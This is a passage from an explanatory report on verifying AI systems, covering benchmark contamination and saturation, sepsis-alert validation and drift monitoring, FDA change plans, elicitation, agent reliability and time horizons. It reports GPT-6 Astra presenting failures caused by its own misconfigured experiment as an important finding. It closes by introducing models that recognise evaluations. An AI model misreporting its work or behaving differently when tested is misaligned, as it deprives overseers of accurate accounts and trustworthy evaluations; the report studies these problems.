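People can catch much of this by reading the answers, but doing so takes a lot of work. First Proof brought together thirty experts for two days to grade at most fifty solutions, without telling them which system had written each one. The experts found adequate citations in only four of GPT-6 Astra's ten solutions, a weakness that a program checking the final answer would have missed. First Proof also subtracted points for wrong answers, so giving no answer was better than guessing. Grading a 5,000-question benchmark this way would be infeasible, but experts could read a random sample to estimate how often the automatic scorer is wrong.

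### Leaked questions

Developers train language models on enormous amounts of text from the internet, which may include a benchmark's questions and answers, a problem called contamination. Suppose 100 of a benchmark's 500 questions have leaked into a model's training data. If the model answers all 100 correctly and 60% of the other 400, it scores 68%, even though it answers only 60% of the questions it hasn't seen. It would then rank above a better model that scored 65% without contamination.

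Evaluators can reduce the risk by writing new questions for each round, as First Proof does, or by using problems that nobody has solved. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom) uses 68 conjectures, all open as of August 2026, from a collection of problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős. An AI system has to prove or disprove a conjecture in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. There is no answer key to leak, and nobody has to grade the proof, but somebody still has to translate each conjecture into Lean correctly.

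Adamczewski and Bloom built the benchmark because announcements of AI successes in mathematics are hard to interpret. Companies publish the solved problems but not the failures, so readers can't work out the success rate. Companies also often leave out the cost and how much mathematicians helped, and different models seldom attempt the same problems. The benchmark fixes the problems in advance, limits spending to $300 per problem and allows no human help. Of the five AI systems tested, GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems (3%) and the others solved none.

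Adamczewski and Bloom do not think these controls remove contamination. A model may assemble a proof from results already in the literature. That can be legitimate research, and it is hard to distinguish recall from research.

Another remedy is to keep the questions secret. NIST does this in the blind-data programme mentioned earlier, the Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation (AITE), launched on 27 July 2026. According to NIST's road map (2026), participation is voluntary and has two tracks. Model providers submit a model, and NIST measures it on the hidden datasets. Data providers submit a task and an original dataset that others can't access, and learn how leading models perform on it. NIST will publish the scores on a leaderboard with measures of uncertainty.

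The data track should interest a buyer more than the leaderboard. If the hospital could submit data on its own admissions, it would get results for its own kind of patient from a body that doesn't sell alerts. The programme is still far from offering this widely. It began with results from one model on three tests, which covered quantum dots (tiny semiconductor devices), genomics and events in videos. In the first of four phases, NIST will accept very few additional tests and models. NIST's *FAQs* also caution against expecting similar results on new data and tasks. Hiding the questions prevents leaks, but they may still differ from those the system will be given in use.

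Keeping benchmarks private may even have side effects. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) simulated a market with six AI companies and 51 groups of customers, in which companies invest partly to raise their benchmark scores. Replacing public benchmarks with private ones brought scores closer to customers' satisfaction on most benchmarks but further from it on a few. In the simulation, making a benchmark private also changed how much weight it gave each ability, sometimes shifting weight away from what customers needed. The paper presents the simulation as a source of hypotheses, so its results are not forecasts, but they suggest that the tasks in a private benchmark need as much scrutiny as those in a public one.

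### Saturation

A benchmark is saturated when the best systems score so close to the maximum that their scores can no longer show which is better. FrontierMath is Epoch AI's set of difficult mathematics problems, and Tier 4 is its research-level part. *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026), an article by the Chinese outlet QbitAI (量子位), reports that GPT-6 Astra solved the last problem in the tier that no AI had solved, and that Epoch then declared the tier saturated. Latent Space gives Astra's score as 97.6%, which OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* rounds to 98%. A better model could score at most 2.4 points higher.

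The usual remedy is a harder benchmark, such as the Erdős problems. Astra scored 97.6% on one benchmark with "FrontierMath" in its name and 3% on another. Both scores are correct, but each depends on how hard the chosen problems were, so neither measures the share of mathematics that Astra can do.

Saturation is a serious defect when ranking systems, but it matters much less when verifying them. If a customer needs a system that solves 90% of a certain kind of problem, a score of 97.6% is evidence that the system is good enough, even if three competitors have the same score. Harder questions could make the benchmark less useful to this customer, because they would no longer resemble the customer's work.

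### Tied on an index, apart at work

Epoch also tests models on tasks from its own work, such as planning research projects and designing graphics, and grades the output by the standards it applies to employees. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reports November results for six models. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra are roughly tied at the top of Epoch's benchmark index. On the work tasks, Astra averaged 65% and Fable averaged 17 points more, but neither met the standard for employees.

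*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports an earlier round of tests, in October, in which the previous versions of the two models both scored 65%. It gives three reasons why benchmarks overstate what models can do at work. Benchmark designers often aim to separate new models from older ones and don't compare them with people. They also prefer tasks that are easy to grade. And developers sometimes train models for the benchmark.

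One of the October failures would be hard to find with an automatic scorer. Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models but set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models. Hong and colleagues stress that 65% does not mean 65% of the work is done, since an employer would reject or send back all of these tasks, and someone has to find and correct the mistakes.

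The 17-point gap is also uncertain. The October round had only eleven tasks. If the November round had about as many, and the difference between the two models had a standard deviation of about 25 points across tasks, the standard error of the average difference would be 25/√11, or about 7.5 points. The true gap on work of this kind could easily be 10 points or 25. Epoch also removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually did it acceptably at the first attempt. This keeps the evaluation difficult, but the average then leaves out work the models can already do.

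Despite these doubts, the comparison is good evidence against using an index to choose between two leading models for a particular job. The work tasks are few and specific to Epoch, which limits what other organisations can conclude from them, although their specificity is useful for Epoch's own decision about what to automate.

### Screening, comparison and regressions

Benchmarks are most useful where a shared set of tasks is an advantage. The simplest case is *screening*. If twelve suppliers offer sepsis alerts, the hospital can use a public benchmark to drop the ones that detect only half the cases, and spend its money evaluating the best three on its own admissions. It should set the cut-off well below its real requirement, because an alert that detects 76% of the benchmark's cases might detect 82% of the hospital's, and a cut-off of 80% would exclude it.

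*Comparison with an existing system* also works well, because both systems run on the same cases and are affected by many of the same peculiarities in them. If a new alert finds 90 more of the 700 sepsis cases than the old one, with the same number of false alarms, it is probably better on next year's patients too, even though the hospital may not know exactly how they differ from its archive. But this doesn't show that the new alert meets the 80% requirement.

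The third use is *detecting regressions*, which are faults that a new version introduces. Suppose the old version of the alert detects 560 of the 700 cases and the new version detects 565. The evaluators should still compare the versions case by case, because the new version may detect 35 cases the old one missed and miss 30 that the old one detected. If 24 of those 30 were among the 100 patients recovering from surgery, and none of the 35 were, detection in that group would have fallen from 50% to 26%.

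A saturated benchmark still works for this purpose, since a drop from 98% to 91% is a clear warning. But if the hospital repeatedly checks releases on the same 700 cases, the best score is partly luck, as it is in tuning. ISO/IEC warn of this problem in competitions with public leaderboards, where entrants can overfit to the held-out data. The hospital therefore needs a separate set of admissions to verify each release.

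## Whether a result carries over to new places and later dates: external validation and drift

Testing on a separate set of admissions protects the hospital from scores that are high by chance, but those admissions still come from one hospital and one period. So the third premise of the verification argument, that the cases represent the operating population, may hold on the day of the evaluation but fail at another hospital, or at the same hospital two years later.

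External validation means testing a finished model on patients from a place or period not used in its development. Many medical AI products reach the market without it. *From Algorithm to Bedside* (2026), a guide for clinicians, describes an analysis of AI devices cleared by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Most had won authorisation on the basis of retrospective studies at a single site.

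### The Epic sepsis model

Epic Systems, a US company that sells software for hospital records, released a sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Epic reported an area under the ROC curve (AUROC) between 0.76 and 0.83.

Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, checked this at the University of Michigan's hospital. They reviewed 38,455 hospitalisations of 27,697 adults between December 2018 and October 2019, during which the model had calculated a score every 15 minutes. Sepsis developed in 2,552 hospitalisations (7%). The AUROC was 0.63 (95% interval 0.62 to 0.64). At a threshold of 6, the model raised alerts in 18% of hospitalisations but missed 1,709 of the sepsis cases, so its sensitivity was 33% and its precision 12%. Only 183 of the septic patients it detected had not received antibiotics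 on time.

The change of hospital explains only part of the gap. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic's developers identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a doctor intervened. The Michigan team used a more clinical definition and excluded scores from after a doctor had intervened. Karandeep Singh, a member of the team, said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but used a different definition. Much of the failure may therefore be a problem with the measure, which is the subject of premise 2.

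Results also differed between hospitals. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools* gives the original model a pooled AUROC of 0.65, with a heterogeneity index of 99.7%, meaning that chance explains almost none of the variation between results. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses. A hospital therefore can't predict from the pooled figure alone how well the model will perform there.

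### What later studies found

Epic released a revised model in 2022. The original had used antibiotics as an input, which partly reflects what doctors already suspect. Hospitals can also tune the revised model on their own records. Three evaluations from 2026 used versions of the same clinical definition, called Sepsis-3:

| Hospitals | Sepsis cases | AUROC | Precision at about 60% sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
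| Four US health systems, tuned locally | 7,401 | 0.82–0.92 | 13–26% |
| Mass General Brigham, trained locally | 5,832 | 0.89 | 20% |
| Tufts Medicine, not tuned | 1,049 | 0.86 | 14.5% |

The first row comes from *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026), which followed 227,091 hospital encounters. The study also ran the original model in the background on the same patients, and its AUROC was only 0.65 to 0.84. This is better evidence of improvement than a comparison with the 0.63 from 2021, because the definition of sepsis had changed in the meantime. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the definition matters. The same set of scores from Mass General Brigham had an AUROC of 0.85, 0.89 or 0.94, depending on which of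 three definitions was used.

Even the improved model needs checking at each site. To detect 60% of cases, Michigan needed a threshold of 14 and Emory Healthcare in Atlanta needed 37, so a hospital that copied another's threshold could get far more alerts or detect far fewer cases than it expected. The published sensitivity also leaves out some patients. Following Epic's advice, Wong, Currey and colleagues excluded patients who became septic within an hour of arrival and had no blood count yet. At Michigan, these patients made up 30% of the sepsis cases. Counting them as misses lowers sensitivity there from 60% to about 42%.

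Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, question the usual way of scoring such models. Their AUROC of 0.86 for Tufts is based on one score per hospitalisation, which is the highest in the eight hours before onset for patients who developed sepsis and the highest of the whole stay for everyone else. Ward staff don't know in advance when onset will come, and the method ignores earlier false alarms in patients who later developed sepsis. When the researchers instead checked whether sepsis followed within eight hours of each score, the AUROC fell to 0.62 and the number of false alerts per true alert rose from 6 to 24.

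Other studies that scored each prediction got better results. Dutta and colleagues found an AUROC of 0.84 over eight hours. This figure is hard to compare with Tuttle and colleagues' because Dutta's model was trained on local data, and Tuttle and colleagues averaged separate results for each hour after admission. The hospital's requirement concerns the share of sepsis admissions detected, so one result per admission is appropriate. Nurses' workload depends on the number of alerts, so the hospital should also measure precision per alert.

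Some models perform well at new sites. Valan, Prakash and colleagues (2025) tested Duke University's Sepsis Watch in the emergency departments of another health system, Summa Health. Its AUROC ranged from 0.906 to 0.960 over 205,005 encounters.

### Three kinds of drift

Drift is a change over time in the inputs, the outcomes or the relation between them. If x stands for a patient's readings and y for whether the patient develops sepsis, each kind of drift changes a different probability:

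- *Drift in inputs* changes P(x). The hospital opens a surgical unit, so more of its patients are recovering from operations. A patient with given readings is still at the same risk, but the alert was weak on surgical patients, so its overall sensitivity falls.
- *Drift in outcome rates* changes P(y). Better infection control cuts the share of patients with sepsis from 7% to 4%, while septic patients look much as they did before. Sensitivity and specificity stay at 80% and 90%, but precision falls from 37.6% to 25%, and the stated probabilities become too high.
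- *Drift in the relation* changes P(y | x). Doctors used to order a blood culture only when they suspected a serious infection. Under a new policy they order one for every patient with a fever. An order is now weaker evidence of sepsis, so a model that relies on it overstates the risk.

Real changes are seldom so neat. The blood-culture policy also increases the number of orders, which is a drift in inputs.

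### Detecting a change in the inputs

Monitoring inputs is cheap because it needs no diagnoses. The hospital could proceed as follows:

1. Choose a reference period, normally the one that the evaluation covered, and record the distribution of each important input and of the scores.
2. Decide how often to compare new patients with the reference, and how large a difference will trigger an investigation.
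3. Calculate the difference for each new period.
4. If it passes the limit, look first for faults in the data, such as a laboratory that has started reporting lactate in different units.
5. If the change is real, measure the alert's errors again on recent cases with confirmed diagnoses.

A common measure for step 3 is the population stability index (PSI), which compares the shares of patients in each group:

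PSI = Σ (new share − old share) × ln(new share / old share)

Suppose the patient mix was originally 50% under 50, 30% aged 50 to 70, and 20% over 70, and is now 40%, 30% and 30%. The youngest group contributes −0.1 × ln(0.8), or 0.022, the middle group contributes nothing, and the oldest contributes 0.1 × ln(1.5), or 0.041. The population stability index (PSI) is about 0.063.

A common rule of thumb is that a PSI below 0.1 is minor and one above 0.25 is serious, regardless of sample size. But with ten groups and only 100 new patients, chance alone produces an average PSI of about 0.09. A PSI of 0.063 almost certainly reflects a real change when there are thousands of patients in each period.

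A real change doesn't always make the alert worse, though. If the alert detects 80% of sepsis cases in every age group, it will still detect 80% after the mix of ages changes.

Missing a harmful change is more dangerous than raising a false alarm. Suppose 20% of patients have a fever, including all of the 7% who have sepsis. Then a new infection spreads, and half of the septic patients no longer have a fever. The share of patients with a fever falls only to 16.5%, which gives a population stability index (PSI) of about 0.008. An alert that depends on fever could miss most of the new cases without the input monitor detecting a problem.

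### Late diagnoses and prevented cases

Only confirmed outcomes can reveal this kind of failure, and they arrive late. Billing codes are available only after discharge, and specialists may need weeks to reread the notes. *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* (2022) suggests monitoring an earlier outcome as a stand-in. For a model that predicts 30-day survival, evaluators could track how well it predicts survival to day five. For sepsis, the stand-in might be an order for antibiotics and a blood culture within a day, but the model's alert prompts such orders.

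Once staff act on an alert, even the final diagnoses become an unreliable test of it. Suppose the alert flags 560 patients who would otherwise develop sepsis, and early antibiotics prevent it in 200 of them. The records then show 360 correct alerts and 1,130 false alarms, because the 200 prevented cases are counted as false alarms. Precision appears to be 24% instead of 37.6%. Sensitivity appears to be 72% (360 out of 500), so the alert seems to fail its requirement because treatment prevented those 200 cases.

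Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, simulated this effect on a published hospital model. Its apparent AUROC fell sharply as treatment became more frequent and more effective, although its real ability to predict had not changed. One remedy they discuss is withholding alerts from randomly chosen patients, which gives accurate figures but becomes hard to defend once doctors rely on the alert. Another is tracking patients' health instead, but this doesn't separate the model's accuracy from staff's trust in it or from the quality of treatment.

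Their own solution is to estimate how many cases the alert prevented and add them back. In the example, 200 prevented cases are 2% of 10,000 admissions, and the alert fires in 14.9% of admissions:

corrected precision = 24.2% + 2% / 14.9% = 37.6%

corrected sensitivity = 1 − 140 / (500 + 200) = 80%

The hospital can't observe the 200, so it has to estimate the effect of early treatment from patient records. That estimate is wrong if doctors chose whom to treat for reasons missing from the records. Ansari and colleagues tested the correction only in simulations, and it covers only models that make one prediction per patient, whereas Epic's makes a new one every 15 minutes. If the model influences care only through its alerts, it doesn't affect the 140 missed cases among the 8,510 patients without an alert, so the hospital can track that number directly, without a correction.

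Alerts can also make a model look better than it is. Under Sepsis-3, a patient counts as septic only if doctors order cultures and antibiotics, and an alert may prompt those orders. Wong, Currey and colleagues acknowledge this problem but are somewhat reassured that sepsis rates did not change after the new model was introduced. This reassurance is limited, because extra diagnoses could have offset prevented cases. The evaluations at Mass General Brigham and Tufts avoided both distortions by running the model without showing its scores to staff.

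Retraining can turn the distortion into a lasting fault in the model. If the records label the 200 rescued patients as "no sepsis", the next version will be trained to rate such patients as low risk and will stop flagging them. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (2025) calls for close surveillance and periodic recalibration. Recalibrating on the same records would repeat the error, so the hospital has to account for the effect of treatment first.

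### Why weekly checks raise false alarms

Suppose the hospital confirms about 14 sepsis cases a week. Each week it tests whether sensitivity has fallen below 80%, accepting a 5% risk of a false alarm per test. Even if nothing has changed, the chance of at least one false alarm over a year is 1 − 0.95⁵², or about 93%. Staff would investigate two or three false alarms a year and might start to ignore the alarms.

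The hospital could divide the 5% by 52, but the weekly test would then raise an alarm only if the alert detected five or fewer of the 14 cases. If sensitivity dropped to 60%, the alarm would take about 17 weeks on average, because each week's test uses none of the data from earlier weeks.

A sequential test, commonly the cumulative sum (CUSUM), accumulates the evidence and accounts for the repeated looks. To watch for a fall in sensitivity from 80% to 60%, the hospital keeps a running total that starts at zero. Each missed case adds ln(0.4/0.2), or 0.69, and each detected case adds ln(0.6/0.8), or −0.29. The total never goes below zero, and an alarm sounds when it reaches 7.

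If sensitivity is still 80%, the total tends to fall back, and the average wait for a false alarm is at least e⁷ (about 1,100) cases, or a year and a half. If sensitivity drops to 60%, the total rises by about 0.1 per case and reaches 7 after about 67 cases, or five weeks. These figures assume that cases are independent. Misses that come in groups would set off more false alarms.

This test is poor at finding small declines. At a sensitivity of 75%, which is below the hospital's requirement, the total still tends to fall, and an alarm would probably take more than a year. Prevented cases also interfere with the test. Ansari and colleagues cite simulations in which a CUSUM test of calibration became less effective as doctors' trust in the model grew.

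### When to validate again

The hospital therefore needs more than one trigger for re-validation. The first is a schedule. Once a year, specialists could reread a random sample of notes, including those of patients without an alert, to catch slow declines in performance. The second is a drift signal that remains after data faults have been ruled out. It should lead to a new measurement straight away, and perhaps to a temporary return to the old paper chart. The third is any change to the model, its threshold or the software that supplies its data.

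Few hospitals seem to do this. *From Algorithm to Bedside* says that most clinical AI tools in use are never systematically re-evaluated, and that funding for it is rare. Dutta and colleagues did calculate their model's AUROC weekly and found no drift, but their study lasted less than six months. Marcus Schabacker of ECRI, a healthcare safety non-profit, urges buyers to decide in advance how they will detect failures and who can take a device offline, according to Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026).

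### US guidance on changing and monitoring medical AI

Under older practice, a manufacturer retraining an approved model might have to apply to FDA again for each significant change. A predetermined change control plan lets FDA review future changes in advance. FDA's final guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (August 2025), recommends that a plan contain a description of the intended changes, the method for developing, validating and implementing them, and an assessment of their impact. The 2024 text of the guidance divides the method into data management, retraining, performance evaluation and update procedures.

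For a sepsis alert, the plan might allow yearly retraining on each hospital's records if the new version's lower confidence limit for sensitivity is at least 80% on fresh cases and its precision is no worse than before. Brown and Szewczyk (2025) explain in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* that some changes still require a new submission, such as those outside the plan or those that fail its criteria. The guidance is not binding.

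The plan's main strength as a form of verification is that it fixes the acceptance criterion before anyone sees the results. But FDA approves a procedure for making new versions without seeing those versions, so a weak evaluation method would pass one bad update after another. A plan for the sepsis alert should specify how evaluators will handle cases the alert prevented, since otherwise the most helpful version could fail the evaluation.

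FDA's guidance on monitoring is less advanced. In September 2025 the agency asked for comments on practical ways to measure devices in real use, including how to detect "changes in input and output" (Newberger, 2025, *Request for Comments*). Its broader guidance on managing AI devices throughout their lives has been a draft since January 2025, and FDA hopes to finish it in fiscal 2027 (Taylor, 2026, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*). In an August 2026 discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI, the agency also asked how to monitor them after release (FDA, 2026).

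FDA has also begun to pay for monitoring of how AI-enabled devices perform in real use. ECRI (2026) announced on 3 December that it had won an FDA contract for this work, and it is looking for US hospitals to help develop a framework for evaluating the devices after deployment.

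## General-purpose models and agents: open tasks, elicited abilities and models that recognise a test

A sepsis alert has one job, so evaluators can count its successes and failures at any hospital and on any date. Hospital staff might use a general-purpose language model assistant, by contrast, to summarise notes, draft discharge letters, book appointments and answer anything else they type. Evaluators cannot list all those requests in advance or draw a random sample of them.

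The requirements are also different, because many of them rule something out. The hospital may require that the assistant never change a prescription without a doctor's approval. This concerns the model's tendencies, or what it does in ordinary use. A government may want to know that a model can't break into a computer network, which depends on the model's abilities, or what it can do when someone draws out its best performance.

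In *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) reviewed 240 documented testing and evaluation practices and found eight assumptions behind them, all of which agents weaken. One is that the system stays the same until someone changes it. If the hospital's assistant keeps notes from earlier conversations, by its second month it is using notes that the evaluators never saw, even though nobody has updated the software. Another is that evaluators can judge the system by its outputs, but an agent may write a perfect discharge letter after opening the wrong patient's record.

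### Elicitation

Elicitation means drawing out a trained model's abilities by adjusting its instructions, tools and computing effort. Suppose a model answers 20% of a set of difficult dosing questions correctly when it has to reply at once, 45% when it can write out its reasoning first, and 80% when it can also search a hospital's guidelines. All three figures are accurate, but only the 80% comes close to what the model can do.

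A single success proves that a model can do a task, but a low score is only weak evidence that it can't, because the evaluators may not have found the right set-up. Suppose the evaluators initially think there is a 50% chance that a model has some dangerous ability, and that their methods would reveal the ability 60% of the time if it were there. If they find nothing, the probability that the model has the ability falls only to 29%. With methods that would reveal it 95% of the time, the probability falls to 5%. Evaluators can roughly estimate how good their methods are by trying them on a model known to have the ability.

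The number of attempts also matters. If a model fails all 50 independent attempts at a task, the rule of three gives a 95% upper confidence bound of about 6% on its success rate. But if the true rate is 6%, someone who tries 50 times has about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once.

In July 2026 the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union, published guidance that treats elicitation as an experiment. Evaluators should divide their questions into three separate sets:

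- an exploratory set of perhaps two to five questions, for trying things out by hand;
- a tuning set, typically 70 to 80% of the questions, for choosing instructions and settings;
- an evaluation set, typically 20 to 30%, which nobody looks at until the tuning is finished.

The Network says that tuning on the questions used for the final score is one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. Its percentages for dividing up the questions are only a rule of thumb, and they can leave too few for the final measurement. With 200 questions, the evaluation set might contain 50, so a score near 50% would have a margin of error of about 14 percentage points either way.

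When the requirement is that a model lack an ability, underestimating the ability is worse than overestimating it. Tuning too little can make a dangerous model look safe, while tuning too closely to the final questions makes a model look more capable than it is, which might delay a harmless product. An evaluator should therefore put a lot of effort into elicitation, but still keep the questions used for tuning separate from the final ones so that the result is meaningful.

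Evaluators should also record which settings they tried and dropped, how much reasoning they allowed, and which company hosted the model, since some providers run a cheaper, less capable version under the same name. A model that refuses to answer gets the same zero as one that doesn't know the answer, so the Network asks evaluators to state whether the model's safeguards were on and how they tried to get past them.

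When eliciting a tendency rather than an ability, evaluators should imitate ordinary use as closely as they can. The hospital wants to know what its assistant does when tired staff type hurried requests, and a score obtained with expertly written instructions wouldn't show that. The Network's guidance helps less here, because it covers automated tests of ability and leaves tendencies, agents and attacks on safeguards to other documents.

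### An agent that works nine times in ten

An ability is of little use to the hospital if it comes and goes. Suppose the assistant has a 90% chance of booking a follow-up appointment correctly, and each run is independent. Its chance of getting five bookings in a row right is

0.9⁵ = 0.59

or 59%. To get all five right nine times out of ten, it would need a success rate of about 98% on each. Its chance of succeeding *at least once* in five tries is 99.999%, so a supplier who counts a task as solved after any success can report a nearly perfect score for the same assistant.

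These figures assume that every booking is equally difficult. Another assistant might always succeed with 90% of booking types and always fail with the rest, for example whenever the patient needs an interpreter. Its average would also be 90%, but it would get all five runs right on 90% of booking types. It would be much easier to manage, because staff could take over the bookings that need an interpreter.

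Researchers at Princeton University measured such differences in 14 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, using more than 500 benchmark runs with five runs per task. Their twelve measures cover four aspects of reliability:

- consistency, whether the agent behaves the same way when it repeats a task;
- robustness, whether it copes with changed wording, data formats and technical faults;
- predictability, whether its stated confidence separates its successes from its failures;
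- safety, how often it breaks set rules and how much harm results.

Accuracy rose steadily among models released between early 2024 and late 2025, but a combined score for the first three aspects improved only slightly. Agents often coped well with technical faults, such as a service that failed to respond, but made mistakes when a request was reworded. On a benchmark of customer service tasks, the most common rule violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount. The researchers call these findings preliminary, and the newest of the models are now a year old, so the gap may now be quite different in size.

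The researchers suggest that 90% accuracy may be enough for an agent whose work a person checks, but not for one that works alone. The hospital could therefore let the assistant draft letters for a doctor to read, but not send letters on its own.

### Time horizons

Evaluators who can't sample every possible task need some other way to summarise what an agent can do. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, uses the length of the task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines an agent's 50% time horizon as the task length, measured by how long a human expert takes, at which the agent is predicted to succeed half the time. The procedure has four steps:

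1. Skilled people do a large set of tasks, mostly in software, and METR records their times.
2. The agent attempts the same tasks.
3. Analysts fit a curve for the agent's chance of success against the human time.
4. They read off the time at which the curve crosses 50%.

A simple form of the curve is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−b × log₂(h/t)))

Here t is the time a skilled person needs, h is the horizon, and b sets how quickly success declines as tasks get longer. If h is 4 hours and b is 0.6, the agent has a 50% chance of completing a four-hour task, 77% for a one-hour task and 23% for a sixteen-hour task. Its 80% horizon is about 48 minutes. The same curve gives a 99% horizon of just over a minute, though few analysts would trust the curve that far from its middle.

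Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026) that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. The best public models had time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, compared with about an hour for the best models of March 2025.

People often misread time horizons. In January, METR (2026) explained that a horizon is not the length of time an AI can work by itself, and that many readers overstate the precision of the measurements. A model with a 27-hour horizon may finish a task that takes a person 27 hours in far less time, or fail at it.

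Time-horizon estimates are quite imprecise. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives the example of Claude Opus 4.6, whose horizon METR estimated at about 12 hours, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The test set had few very long tasks, and analysts had often guessed how long those would take humans instead of measuring it. In March, METR (2026) corrected a modelling mistake, which lowered some recent models' horizons by up to 20%. It also warned that results were becoming more sensitive to the choice of analysis as models solved more of the tasks.

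Human completion times are uncertain even when measured. METR used the average time of successful attempts, and ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that accounting for failed human attempts raises the horizons by 28 to 47%. A consistent error as large as the typical difference between two people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time, which matters most to forecasters, changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But a buyer who wants to verify that an agent can handle day-long tasks needs the horizon itself, which is much less certain.

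The curve also assumes that difficulty rises evenly with each doubling of human time. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, checked this on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty hardly changes between tasks that take humans about 2 minutes and those that take 30. Increasing a horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than increasing it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

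A time horizon also depends on the kind of task used to measure it. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two tasks from the November work that required judgement. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful. In the other, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Neither result contradicts the 27-hour horizon, which was measured on different tasks. The hospital could measure a horizon on a small scale by timing staff on fifty administrative jobs of different lengths and running the assistant on the same fifty.

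### Scripts, attackers, ordinary users and trials

All these measurements leave out the people who use the system. Evaluators can bring them in by several methods, which answer different questions:

| Method | Who uses the system | What it can show | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model test | Nobody; a script supplies the requests | Whether a claimed ability is there, and whether a new version is worse | Misunderstandings and follow-up questions |
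| Red teaming | People trying to make it fail | That a failure is possible | How often ordinary users would meet it |
| Field test | People using it for realistic purposes | How it behaves in normal use | Rare failures, and what people would have managed without it |
| Randomised trial | People assigned by chance to work with or without it | The difference it makes to what they achieve | Small effects, when few people take part |

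NIST tried the first three together in a pilot of ARIA, its programme for assessing the risks and impacts of AI. Amironesei, Godil and colleagues (2025) report in *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* that five organisations submitted seven applications. Each application addressed at least one of three scenarios: discussing a television series without revealing the plot, planning meals around a person's diet, or planning a journey without inventing facts.

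The model tests used short scripts. The meal script had eight requests for Independence Day hamburgers and hot dogs, including versions for a vegetarian and for someone with a nut allergy. Red teamers had to make the applications break their rules, for instance by getting the travel planner to suggest driving from San Diego to Honolulu. Field testers planned their own meals and trips, then filled in a questionnaire. Seven annotators judged 508 of the resulting conversations.

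NIST (2025) combined the judgements into risk scores from 0 to 10, and gives three examples in which a higher score means more risk:

| Application | Model test | Red teaming | Field test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travel planner | 0.72 | 2.88 | 2.36 |
| Television guide | 2.29 | 3.55 | 4.29 |
| Meal planner | 6.30 | 3.39 | 2.80 |

NIST cautions against comparing the applications, because each did a different task. But the method that found the most risk was different for each application. Running only the scripts would have revealed almost no problems with the travel planner, and running only the field test would have missed most of the meal planner's problems.

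These scores are rough, though. The model-test scores come only from annotators, while scores from the other two kinds of test also include the testers' own impressions, so part of the difference may reflect who was judging. In the field test of the television guide, users gave a worse score than the annotators (5.00 against 3.58), but they gave the other two applications a better one. In one set of annotations, the annotators had to decide 741 times whether an application had broken a rule, and 111 times they couldn't tell. NIST lists the treatment of measurement uncertainty as work still to do, so nobody can yet tell whether 2.88 and 2.36 really differ.

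A field test can't show what people would have achieved without the AI. This matters most when the worry is that a model will help a beginner do something dangerous. A model may answer expert biology questions correctly and still be of no use to someone with no laboratory experience. Human uplift studies directly measure how much the AI helps, by comparing people who have it with people who have only what is already available, such as internet search.

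The largest such study in a real laboratory is probably *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong and colleagues, February 2026). It randomly assigned 153 novices to work with either the internet alone or the internet and language models from mid-2025. The main outcome was whether a participant completed a core set of laboratory tasks. 5.2% of the AI group and 6.6% of the internet-only group did so, and the difference was not statistically significant.

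The trial gives better evidence about real assistance than any question-and-answer benchmark, but it doesn't show that the models gave no help. Only nine people completed the core tasks. If AI had doubled the completion rate from 6.6% to 13.2%, a trial of this size would have missed the effect about seven times in ten. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. An analysis that pooled the tasks estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62, which includes both a slight hindrance and a large benefit. Trials also take months, and developers release new models in the meantime. The models in this trial were more than half a year old when the results appeared, so the results can't verify that a model released in late 2026 meets a requirement.

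### When a model recognises the test

Premise 5 of the verification argument is that the system behaves in use as it did under evaluation. Unlike the sepsis alert, a language model can often recognise an evaluation, because test cases tend to have invented names, oddly tidy files and a tempting opportunity to misbehave. This recognition is called evaluation awareness.

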